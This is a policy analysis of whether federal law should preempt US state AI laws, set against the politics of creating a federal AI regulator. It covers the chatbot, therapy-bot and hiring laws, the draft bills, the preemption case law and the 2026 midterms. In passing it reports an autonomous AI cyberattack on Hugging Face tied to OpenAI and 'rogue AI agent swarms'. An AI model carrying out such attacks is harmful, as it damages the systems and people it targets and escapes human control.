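Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies because much of the work is the same whatever a company's size. If following a dozen states' chatbot rules costs $300,000 a year in legal and engineering time, that is 10 percent of revenue for a start-up earning $3 million and 0.003 percent for a company earning $10 billion.

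For this reason, a16z argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that laws like those proposed in California and New York burden small developers with no ties to the state. a16z invests in start-ups, so it has a stake in the outcome. The argument is weak when applied to the frontier laws that passed, since SB 53's main duties apply only to the largest developers. Engine objects that rules for the largest models also affect the start-ups that build on them. A start-up that rents access to a model doesn't have to publish a framework or report to California, but it might pay more or wait longer for new versions, just as it might under a national regulator.

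The argument is much stronger for chatbots. By Brennen's count, states enacted 14 companion-chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, and most build on laws that California and New York passed the year before. A start-up can handle the common requirements, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine and responding to talk of suicide, by following them in every state. But Republican-backed bills are more likely to demand strong age checks, which are expensive and annoy adult customers. Oregon also lets individuals sue. A company that follows Oregon's rule everywhere still faces those lawsuits in Oregon, and a start-up might not survive losing one.

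Following the strictest rule everywhere also fails when that rule is a ban. Illinois barred AI from conducting therapy with patients in 2025, the same year Utah allowed mental health chatbots that identify themselves as AI and don't sell users' information. Maine banned therapy chatbots in 2026. A company whose only product is a therapy chatbot can't adopt the Illinois rule nationwide without going out of business. It has to find out where its users are, block the ones in Illinois and Maine, and watch for changes in other states' laws.

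Other companies that use AI can comply with differing state laws more easily. Nebraska forbids health insurers from denying care based solely on an algorithm, Texas doesn't let an automated system make the decision, and Colorado requires a qualified person to make the final decision when AI recommends a denial. An insurer that has a qualified person decide every denial should satisfy all three. Insurers are also used to answering to a different regulator in each state.

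States also impose costs when they change their own rules, as Colorado did. Its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination would have created what Governor Polis called a "complex compliance regime," according to R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with lighter duties to notify and disclose, which begin in January 2027. Companies that prepared early may have paid for risk programs that were never required. A national law would spare them from changes by fifty legislatures, though Congress and federal agencies change their rules too.

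The cost argument is therefore weak for frontier developers, at least while the state laws remain this similar. These developers are among the richest companies in the country, they can meet most of the three laws' requirements with one set of documents, and Congress may impose the largest extra cost, the Illinois audit, anyway. The argument is considerably stronger for small companies that sell chatbots or AI health products in many states. But the main proposals for preemption would mostly help the companies that need it less, giving OpenAI much more relief than the start-up with the therapy chatbot, because they tend to displace state laws on frontier models and spare state rules on child safety.

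## Whether federal law should displace state law

Most federal bills that would override state AI laws would also create a regulator, but Congress could do either without the other. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business practices nationwide, while every state enforces its own consumer protection law. The moratorium that the Senate defeated in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws without giving any federal office new powers.

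The two usually appear together because lawmakers accept one in exchange for the other, as in the bargain between Obernolte and Trahan. Other House members have tried to avoid that bargain. On November 19, 2026, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, outlined a SAFE AI Act with safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the plan "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy stressed that it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

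### What each bill would override

The June draft of the Great American AI Act has the broadest preemption clause of the House texts. It would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The draft's safety duties apply only to frontier developers, so a state would lose power over the maker of a small hiring model without any federal rule taking its place. Roll Call reported that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would displace California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

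The U.S. House of Representatives draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model counts as a developer too. The draft exempts general laws, such as those against fraud, and lawsuits under the common law (judge-made rules, such as negligence). It also exempts laws about what happens once a model is in use.

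The ban on state laws would expire on the same day as the draft's system of IVO audits. That would give both sides a reason to negotiate again, but if Congress did nothing, the federal audits would end just as the states regained their powers.

The FRONTIER Act limits preemption by subject. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how they handle catastrophic risks
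- outside audits or verification of that work
- reports of safety incidents

The U.S. House bill expressly lets states protect minors, regulate the people and companies that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. Unlike the June draft, it sets no expiry date for the ban.

All three areas mainly concern information that a developer must publish, report or show to an outsider. A state law that set a minimum level of safety, or let officials shut a model down in an emergency, would not fit well in any of them. Federal law might therefore displace the independent tests in Newsom's November plan but not its emergency shutdown, which could burden a developer far more than any report. The developer would argue that a state shutdown interferes with the federal procedure for emergency orders, and a court might agree.

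The timing is also awkward because the ban on new state obligations would apply immediately, while a large developer would have a year after the bill became law to publish its federal safety framework.

Trahan's November revisions would make the federal standards a floor and keep stronger state laws. The Senate draft that Stan described would instead displace state law, though how much is unclear without a published text.

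### How a court would read the clauses

When a federal statute says that it preempts state law, a judge starts with the words Congress chose. Bullock compares three phrases:

- "Relating to" is very broad. It can displace any state law that has a connection with the federal subject or refers to it.
- "Expressly regulates" is narrow. It comes from the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on junk email, and displaces a state law only if that law's own text names and regulates the forbidden subject.
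- "Specifically regulating", the June draft's phrase, falls somewhere between them. No existing preemption statute uses it, so there is no direct precedent.

Suppose a state bans the sale of any chatbot whose developer did not remove weapons manuals from the training data. A judge who looked only at the text would treat the law as a regulation of sales and uphold it. But Bullock expects courts to consider the law's practical effect, which is to regulate training, because a developer can comply only by changing how it trains the model.

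His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2012. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, but California argued that its ban regulated sales, not slaughterhouses. The Court rejected this argument because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise any state could control slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in a way it disliked.

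The comparison is good but not exact. Bullock concedes that the meat statute's wording was broader. The June draft also protects state laws on "offering" and "distribution", which would help a state defend a sales ban. Its statement of purpose refers to state regulation "specifically targeting" development, which suggests that Congress cared about a law's target as well as its effects.

A federal floor needs careful wording too. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal statute said that meeting its car safety standards did not exempt a carmaker from common-law liability. The Supreme Court still blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. If Congress wants to let states demand more of AI developers, it should say that a state may forbid something even if federal rules permit it.

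Vague wording can deter state enforcement even before a judge rules. The 2025 moratorium exempted "generally applicable" laws, and Lenhart (2025) wrote about it in *Do We Need a ‘NIST for the States’?* that "ambiguity favors monopolies." A large company can litigate every gray area, while a state attorney general with a handful of lawyers may drop cases that the exemption would have allowed.

### Three state laws under each clause

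The table shows how SB 53, a rule protecting children who use chatbots, and a law on hiring algorithms would probably fare.

| State law | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Most of it falls for three years | Depends on what "new" means | Stays |
| Chatbot rule for children | Stays if companies can comply without retraining the model | Stays | Stays |
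| Hiring-algorithm law | Duties on employers mostly stay; duties on developers fall | Stays | Stays |

Commentators disagreed about what the June draft would do to SB 53. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would not override the state frontier laws, whereas DLA Piper's *US Federal* said it could preempt all three. DLA Piper's reading is better, because a safety framework describes how a developer tests a model and decides whether to release it, and the draft counts both as development. California might keep the duty to report incidents involving models already in use, and it could probably still protect whistleblowers, because those protections govern how employers treat their staff.

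Whether SB 53 would survive the FRONTIER Act depends on the word "new", which the bill does not define. If it means "passed after this Act", SB 53 survives in full. If it means "beyond what this Act requires", California can enforce only the duties that match federal ones. The Illinois audit requirement is harder to classify, because the legislature has already passed the law but the first audits are not due until 2028. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in 2027, a developer could argue that the requirement was new, while Illinois could argue that it predated the Act. The sponsors' summary, as described by Ripon Advance, refers to uniform standards that avoid a patchwork, which supports the developer's reading. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by adding a cutoff date to the bill.

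Chatbot rules show why the practical test matters. A company can remind teenagers to take a break by adding a timer to its app, so under the June draft a state could still require such reminders. But to stop a chatbot from ever encouraging self-harm, the company may have to fine-tune the model. The draft treats fine-tuning as development, so it might displace a state law requiring that safeguard. DLA Piper thinks the draft would spare laws on companion bots, while Bullock is less sure about laws such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by expressly protecting state rules on content that promotes self-harm to minors.

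A state law on hiring software can put duties on the employer, the developer or both. The June draft would let states require employers to tell applicants about the software and check its decisions for racial bias, because those rules regulate use. A requirement that developers test for bias before selling the software regulates development, so the draft would displace it. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's SB 189, the lighter law that replaced the state's 2024 act.

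The draft defines a developer so broadly that an employer becomes one by fine-tuning a hiring model on its own past decisions. The employer could then argue that a state may not make it test the model for bias before using it. Yet this is when a test is most useful, because the model may have learned the employer's old prejudices. Ordinary civil rights law would still apply, but usually only after someone had lost a job. The FRONTIER Act does not displace hiring laws, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover discrimination.

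### When Congress is silent

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts infer from this that states may not burden such trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this limit the dormant commerce clause, and it restricts states in two main ways.

Courts almost always strike down a state law that favors local businesses over out-of-state ones. In 2005, the Supreme Court struck down Michigan and New York rules that let local wineries ship wine to customers on easier terms than out-of-state wineries. Courts usually uphold a law that treats both alike, unless its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

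Businesses had also argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control what companies do in other states. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) largely rejected that argument. California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in cramped pens, wherever the farm was. California imports almost all of its pork, so nearly all the cost of new pens fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers said their supply chain made it impractical to keep California's pork separate, so one state's rule would govern the whole industry.

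All nine justices refused to strike down a law just because it had large effects outside the state. The producers also lost on the balancing test, five to four, but the five in the majority did not agree on why. Some thought judges could not weigh the welfare of pigs against money, and others thought the producers had not described a large enough burden. Six of the nine justices said the balancing test remained valid.

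SB 53 would probably pass these tests. It treats a developer in Texas the same as one in California, and publishing a framework costs little compared with training a frontier model. Frazier's point that a developer can't make a separate model for each state would count as part of the burden, but the pork producers made a similar argument and lost. A state would have a weaker case if it tried to control conduct wholly outside its borders, for example by ordering a company in Texas to stop training a model that nobody in the state uses.

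California banned the sale of two kinds of pork. It lost in *Harris* because Congress had already legislated on slaughterhouses, and it won in *Ross* because Congress had not legislated on the size of pig pens. A company that wants relief from state AI laws therefore has a much better chance of getting it from Congress than from a dormant commerce clause challenge.

### What Congress did with earlier technologies

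In a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins examined six areas in which Congress took over some or all of the regulation.

| Area | What prompted Congress | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Air travel | Fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft following separate flight rules | Created one federal system for airspace in 1958; barred state rules on airline rates, routes and services in 1978 |
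| Car emissions | California set limits, and New York and Pennsylvania considered their own | Authorized national standards in 1965; overrode the states in 1967, with a waiver for California |
| Nutrition labels | Many states considered labeling bills in the late 1980s | Set national labels that states can enforce but not change |
| Genetically modified food | Vermont required labels, and about half the states had similar proposals pending | Replaced Vermont's rule with a much weaker federal one |
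| Drugs and medical devices | High-profile accidents, among other things | Expanded the FDA's powers; wrote preemption into statutes in 1966 and 1976 |
| Nuclear power | Reactor accidents in 1961 and 1966 | Created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

They found three main reasons for preemption: to keep conflicting state laws from breaking up a national industry, to restrain a state that was imposing its preferences on the country, and to use federal expertise. Differences between state laws were seldom enough by themselves. The industry also had to form a national market in which the benefits of large-scale production outweighed the benefits of letting each state choose its own rules.

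Vermont's law on labeling genetically modified food provoked Congress into acting within a month of taking effect. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that Congress had reasons to act beyond the law being unusual. Experts broadly agreed that the food was no riskier than any other, so the label might mislead shoppers, and other states looked likely to follow Vermont. Their conditions for federal action are that a state's rule is unusual, that it is flawed, and that it has a real prospect of becoming the national standard. When their study appeared, they thought Colorado's AI law might meet the first two conditions but not the third. Colorado has since replaced that law, and Tennessee's felony for training conversational AI is now a better candidate for federal action.

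Congress also tended to act once conflicting state laws had begun to multiply but before the states were deeply attached to them. Companies were willing to bargain at that point because they feared additional state rules more than a single federal one. Frontier AI has partly reached this stage: three states have passed laws, but the laws mostly agree.

The study is limited mainly to technologies on which Congress acted. It leaves out cases such as data breaches, where Congress let the states' notification laws stand.

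Aviation is the clearest precedent for exclusive federal control. Airlines follow one set of safety rules, and fatal crashes are now rare. But when several states tried to use their general consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements, the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that they could not, because the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 preempted state laws "relating to" rates. Passengers have had to rely on the federal Department of Transportation for protection. Exclusive control worked well for safety, where federal oversight was strong, but poorly for consumer protection, which the department neglected.

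Congress shared control over car emissions with California. Carmakers found two standards manageable, California's and the federal one, and since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's but not write a third. New cars became far cleaner, partly because California kept adopting stricter rules. The weakness of this arrangement is that California needs a federal waiver to set its own standards. In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions canceling three of these waivers, including one for the state's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035, and California sued.

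### A ceiling, a floor or a limited trade

The best argument for a federal ceiling is that some decisions work only if one government makes them. Suppose testers find a dangerous flaw in a model that hospitals use to defend their networks. The Commerce Department lets the hospitals keep using the model while the developer repairs it, but California orders the developer to shut it down everywhere. If the developer obeys California, it undoes the federal decision for hospitals in all fifty states. The White House argues more broadly, in a legislative framework described in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* that a federal framework will help consumers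 and industry only if it preempts state laws, because a patchwork of laws proved costly for other digital technologies.

Contradictory state requirements for developers, or one extreme state law that changed models nationwide, would be good evidence for a federal ceiling on state rules. So would a federal regulator with a record of enforcing its own rules. The cost evidence so far weighs against a ceiling for frontier developers. The hospital example supports exclusive federal control only over emergency orders, and the FRONTIER Act's clause doesn't clearly provide that control.

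A floor protects people when federal law is out of date or officials won't enforce it. SB 53's definition of a safety incident didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, and California's legislature can amend the definition next year. If Congress wrote the same mistake into a ceiling, no state could correct it. This is why Bullock worries less about the state laws the June draft would cancel than about those it would prevent in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be greater and easier to see. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gives nothing in return. The claim that it gives nothing is too strong, since the draft would introduce audits that California and New York don't require.

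The case for a floor would be stronger if the Commerce Department missed its deadlines, or if states kept copying each other's laws, which would keep the extra cost low. It would be weaker if states began requiring separate audits of the same risk.

Bullock prefers what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would displace only state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, in exchange for strong federal rules on the same matters. The main advantage is political. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that major preemption laws have typically been bipartisan. Companies also have little reason to support a new federal regulator if they must still answer to every state. A narrow trade would leave state rules on child safety and hiring in place, so defenders of those rules would have less reason to oppose it.

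The FRONTIER Act comes close to this trade, but a state could lose its power to regulate before the federal government used its own. If no verifier ever qualified for a license, the largest developers would not have to undergo a federal IVO assessment, and states could not add a similar requirement. Congress could fix this by having preemption in each area begin only when the matching federal duty takes effect, and end if the duty lapses. With that condition, the trade would be good if the federal rules were at least as strict as the state rules they replaced and the Commerce Department enforced them.

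## Why Congress has not created an AI agency

Senators have proposed various forms of a federal AI agency since 2023, but neither chamber has voted on one. Republicans have twice tried and failed to preempt state AI laws without creating a regulator. Since June 2026, lawmakers have tried to combine a federal agency with preemption.

### The agency proposals of 2023

Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, reintroduced his Digital Platform Commission Act in May 2023, two days after Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he favored licensing advanced AI. The bill proposed a five-member commission to write rules for online platforms, and the new version also covered companies whose services mostly produce content by algorithm. The Senate Commerce Committee never voted on the bill, which expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

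Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal for a licensing body made less progress. They published it in September 2023 as a one-page framework and did not turn it into a bill. They did introduce a much narrower bill that would have denied AI companies the legal immunity that protects websites from lawsuits over what users post. That December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected.

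That autumn, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, hosted the AI Insight Forums, closed meetings with executives, researchers and unions. They led to a 2024 roadmap of priorities. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) lists these as innovation, national security, and limiting harm to workers and cybersecurity. The roadmap left legislation to the committees and did not propose a new agency.

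These proposals had little organized support in Congress, and AI companies had no strong reason to back them. No state had yet passed a law on frontier developers, so accepting a federal regulator would not have spared a company from any such law. The first, California's SB 53, came two years later.

### Preemption on its own

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The bill used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority. Because reconciliation excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget, Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on $500 million of broadband money.

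Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so they could pass the bill with up to three defections. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about losing state laws that protect children and musicians. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that included exemptions, decided the exemptions were too weak, and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate agreed 99 to 1 on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

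That margin overstates the opposition. Once the deal with Blackburn collapsed, the moratorium was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. By September he was promoting preemption again, with a framework that Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) called a "light-touch" approach that could override state rules.

House Republican leaders made the second attempt in the autumn, through the annual defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so a provision in it can become law even if it could not pass alone. Trump publicly backed the idea in November. But the defense bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded in early December that preemption would have to go in another bill. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws about a week later.

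Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers throughout 2025, and preemption still failed. Anyone who wanted it would have to offer something in return.

### A trade that either side can refuse

Most Republican leaders want Congress to preempt state AI laws, while most Democrats who would consider preemption want strong federal rules in exchange. A deal has to leave both sides better off than they would be with no law, which is hard to achieve.

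The first reason is that the lack of a federal law suits Democrats better than developers. A California Democrat who rejects a federal deal still has SB 53, and may soon have Newsom's stronger plan as well. Each new state law lets Democrats demand more for their votes. It also gives developers more reason to accept those demands, but their allies in Congress don't have to do the same.

The second reason is timing. In June 2026 Democrats could reasonably hope to win the House and write a better bill in January. Ted Lieu told Roll Call that month that he would have a framework by the end of the year "for when Democrats are in control next year".

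Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act draft on June 4, and objections came from several directions:

- The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which Lieu leads with Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, rejected the draft the same day. Its statement said that the text "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be a basis for productive talks.
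- The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).
- Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that states had been the backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled.
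- Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".
- Scalise supported preemption but said he would look to Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, for an AI bill instead of Obernolte.

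Industry groups also objected, the Washington Examiner reported. Trahan's office had tried to soften the preemption by saying that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still enforcing the standards. That addressed the worry that nobody would enforce the rules, but it did not help states that wanted to write stricter ones.

The sponsors then compromised on preemption. In July the FRONTIER Act limited it to three subjects, and Trahan's November revisions would let states keep stronger rules. These concessions won over some critics, including Bullock. In September Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI.

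Each concession also removes part of what attracted Republicans. Scalise wants to override "bad local policies", but a federal floor would override almost none of them, so a Republican who accepted one would have to want the federal regulator for its own sake. Some do, including Hawley, who has sponsored a federal testing bill with Blumenthal, and Maloy, who joined two Democrats in outlining a bill with a floor. But there are probably not yet enough of them to pass a bill over their leaders' objections.

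### Sixty votes

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. With 53 seats, Republicans needed at least seven Democrats, so the talks among Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar mattered more than any House bill.

Those talks briefly looked promising. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Nineteen days later, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement" and that any committee vote would have to wait for the session afterward (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

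Republican leaders gave their members little reason to hurry. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported their positions in mid-September, a week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that AI might destroy humanity. Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, said that developers could police themselves. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, didn't expect any proposal to get a vote in the time left. Tillis rejected the word "hoax", but he too wanted the industry to write the first rules and Congress to make some of them law later.

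Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not in the negotiations. She opposes preemption if the federal standard is weak, and she wants independent testing. Even if Klobuchar had agreed on a text with Thune and Cruz, she might still have had trouble finding six more Democrats to vote for it.

A Senate majority can abolish the 60-vote rule at any time. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, ran against Schumer for majority leader in November partly on changing it. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) describes a press conference where he complained that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI, and said that its procedures let powerful companies stall bills indefinitely. Schumer won, so the rule will probably survive. That makes it harder to pass an AI agency in 2027, but would also make it harder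 for a later Republican majority to abolish one.

### Too many committees

A bill normally needs a committee's approval before the full chamber considers it, and the committee's chair decides whether to hold that vote. Stan reported that Cruz canceled a committee vote on the Senate draft before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

Many congressional committees can claim jurisdiction over AI. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees the department that houses CAISI. The Senate Judiciary Committee has a subcommittee on privacy and technology, and the House Judiciary Committee has a subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). Hawley planned to investigate OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack through a Homeland Security subcommittee on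 disaster management, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

The department chosen to regulate AI determines which congressional committee oversees the regulator. A committee chair who approves an AI office in a department that another committee oversees permanently gives up influence over that office. This helps explain why the bills name so many different departments.

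On November 19 John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, suggested a way around the problem in a letter to Schumer and Van Hollen, who were then competing for his vote. He asked them to consider a Select Committee on AI with "the power and resources" to help the Senate keep up (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had already made a similar call in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Gallego also asked for a committee, after a researcher quit Anthropic with a warning about AI systems that improve themselves (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Lieu has privately pitched the idea for the House.

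Van Hollen responded by proposing instead a joint committee of both chambers to develop bipartisan bills, since AI touches every standing committee. The existing committees would keep their oversight work. He would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until lawmakers stopped funding it in 1995. Schumer's office replied that he had been working on an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs for months, which suggests that he means to leave the work with them. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described Senate Democrats as still debating the quickest route.

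Whether a special committee would help depends on its powers. Most select and joint committees can hold hearings and make recommendations but cannot send a bill to the floor. A committee like that would add more hearings and leave the chairs of the existing committees in control.

From 1946 to 1977, Congress gave a single committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, power over nearly all nuclear legislation in both chambers, so bills did not stall between rival committees. But its members became close allies of the nuclear industry, and few others in Congress could check them. An AI committee with the same powers could pass a bill faster, but it might have the same problem.

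Senators Hickenlooper and Van Hollen both want independent evaluation of AI companies, accountability for developers, and limits on systems that improve themselves. Hickenlooper does not call for a new regulator in his letter, and Giella's account of Van Hollen's plan does not include one. Someone would have to enforce these duties, but senators can agree on them and put off the argument about who should do it.

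### Campaign money and public opinion

Both sides of the preemption argument have spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors a single set of light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which Carson also helps run. The group supports candidates who favor AI safeguards and oppose preempting state laws without strong federal ones.

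Political spending makes compromise riskier for lawmakers who attempt it. In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, while she was sponsoring one of the strictest federal bills available. A Republican who accepted a strong regulator could expect similar pressure from opponents of strict regulation. Lawmakers who do nothing attract less of this pressure, although that may change as voters come to care more about AI.

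Most Americans do want AI rules. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 91 percent said the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI systems, and 74 percent said they don't trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

The first figure is weak evidence of which government people want to act. Someone who wants a federal licensing agency, someone who prefers California's law and someone who would be satisfied with voluntary testing could all say yes to guardrails. The poll that Gonzalez and colleagues cite, in which 82 percent supported a federal AI agency, is more relevant. But people can support an agency and still want to keep state laws, and they often approve of a new public body until they hear what it would cost or forbid.

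Public opinion this broad and vague pressures Congress to act without showing which policy voters want. It is also unclear how much AI influenced votes in November. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", but Smith writes that it was rarely the headline issue.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. They will choose the committee chairs, decide which bills get votes, and be able to issue subpoenas.

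A Democratic majority would give power to some people who disliked the June compromise. The senior member of the majority party on a committee usually becomes its chair, so Cantwell would lead Senate Commerce. In the House, Frank Pallone is the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, and Zoe Lofgren is the senior Democrat on Science. Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) lists both as ex officio co-chairs of the commission that rejected the draft.

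Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. If every Democrat voted together at that number, they would need:

- no Republicans to win a simple majority
- 4 Republicans to end debate (60 − 56)
- 11 Republicans to override a veto (67 − 56), along with two-thirds of the House

Finding four Republicans is realistic, and Hawley could be one, but finding eleven is much harder. Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and he has opposed federal AI legislation even while his administration has been supervising developers informally. Republicans who might vote for a bill he tolerated would be more reluctant to override his veto.

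A veto is not certain, though. The accord the White House arranged in September left open the possibility that its promises would one day become law. Congress could also attach the bill to legislation the president's party wants. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal websites' legal immunity, which Hawley later tried to deny to AI companies. Congress overrode him within days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. But those lawmakers were voting for military pay and weapons, and many Republicans might refuse to include an AI agency in such a bill.

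Democrats also have a new reason to hesitate over the FRONTIER Act, which gives its strongest powers to the commerce secretary. In November, Jeffries promised to investigate "corrupt abuse of power by Howard Lutnick and the Department of Commerce" in connection with the chipmaker Nvidia. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) includes his statement in its list of planned inquiries. Democrats would find it awkward to spend the spring investigating Lutnick and then let him decide which AI models Americans may use. Trahan's proposal for a Senate-confirmed office head would ease the problem somewhat. Waiting for another president would solve it, but would leave the country without a regulator for two years.

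By early December, no proposal had got further than a committee vote.

| Proposal | Latest stage | As of |
|---|---|---|
| House bill to write CAISI into law | Approved unanimously by the science committee | June 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal asking Senate leaders for a vote | September 2026 |
| Lieu's bill on shutting down rogue AI | Introduced; Lieu seeking support | September 2026 |
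| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Unpublished; talks at a standstill | September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee; Trahan proposing revisions | November 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline only | November 2026 |

The bill that got furthest would secure an existing office. Even the FRONTIER Act will have to start again in January under new committee chairs.

### Waiting for a shock

Some people who follow Congress think a serious enough disaster would overcome all these obstacles. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, observes that the two parties now cooperate most often in response to crises. He notes that after the pandemic and the January 6 attack, Congress passed $1.2 trillion in infrastructure spending, a $280 billion semiconductor and research law, and the first major gun safety law in decades.

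These three laws are weak precedents for an AI agency. None created a new regulator, and two mainly provided money, which is easier to agree on than restrictions.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a better test. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed something like it in 2007, and Congress ignored the idea. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and millions of people lost their jobs or homes in the recession that followed. Congress created the bureau in July 2010.

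The crisis did lead to a new agency, but conditions were favorable. Warren's proposal was ready before the crisis, which supports Bullock's case for preparing early, and President Obama wanted the agency. The Senate passed the law with exactly 60 votes, three of them from Republicans, after senators had agreed to place the bureau inside the Federal Reserve rather than make it fully separate. Even under these conditions, the process took 22 months. At that pace, a process that began with the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 would produce a law in May 2028, when Trump will still be president.

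The attack was also a much smaller shock than the financial crisis. It injured nobody, and most Americans lost nothing. It still led to new bills, letters and investigations, and Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" when they asked for a vote. That vote had not happened by early December.

The bureau's history offers one encouraging sign for people who want both a national regulator and state rules. Its founding law let states give consumers more protection than federal law did. Banks would have preferred a limit on what states could add, but after the crisis they were in a poor position to insist on one. A serious AI disaster might weaken developers in the same way, and Congress could then create a regulator without preempting state rules in exchange. But Congress might also panic and give broad emergency powers to whichever existing office was most readily available, with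 fewer of the safeguards that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have had time to write.

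## Whether a new agency would have the legal power, money and staff to work

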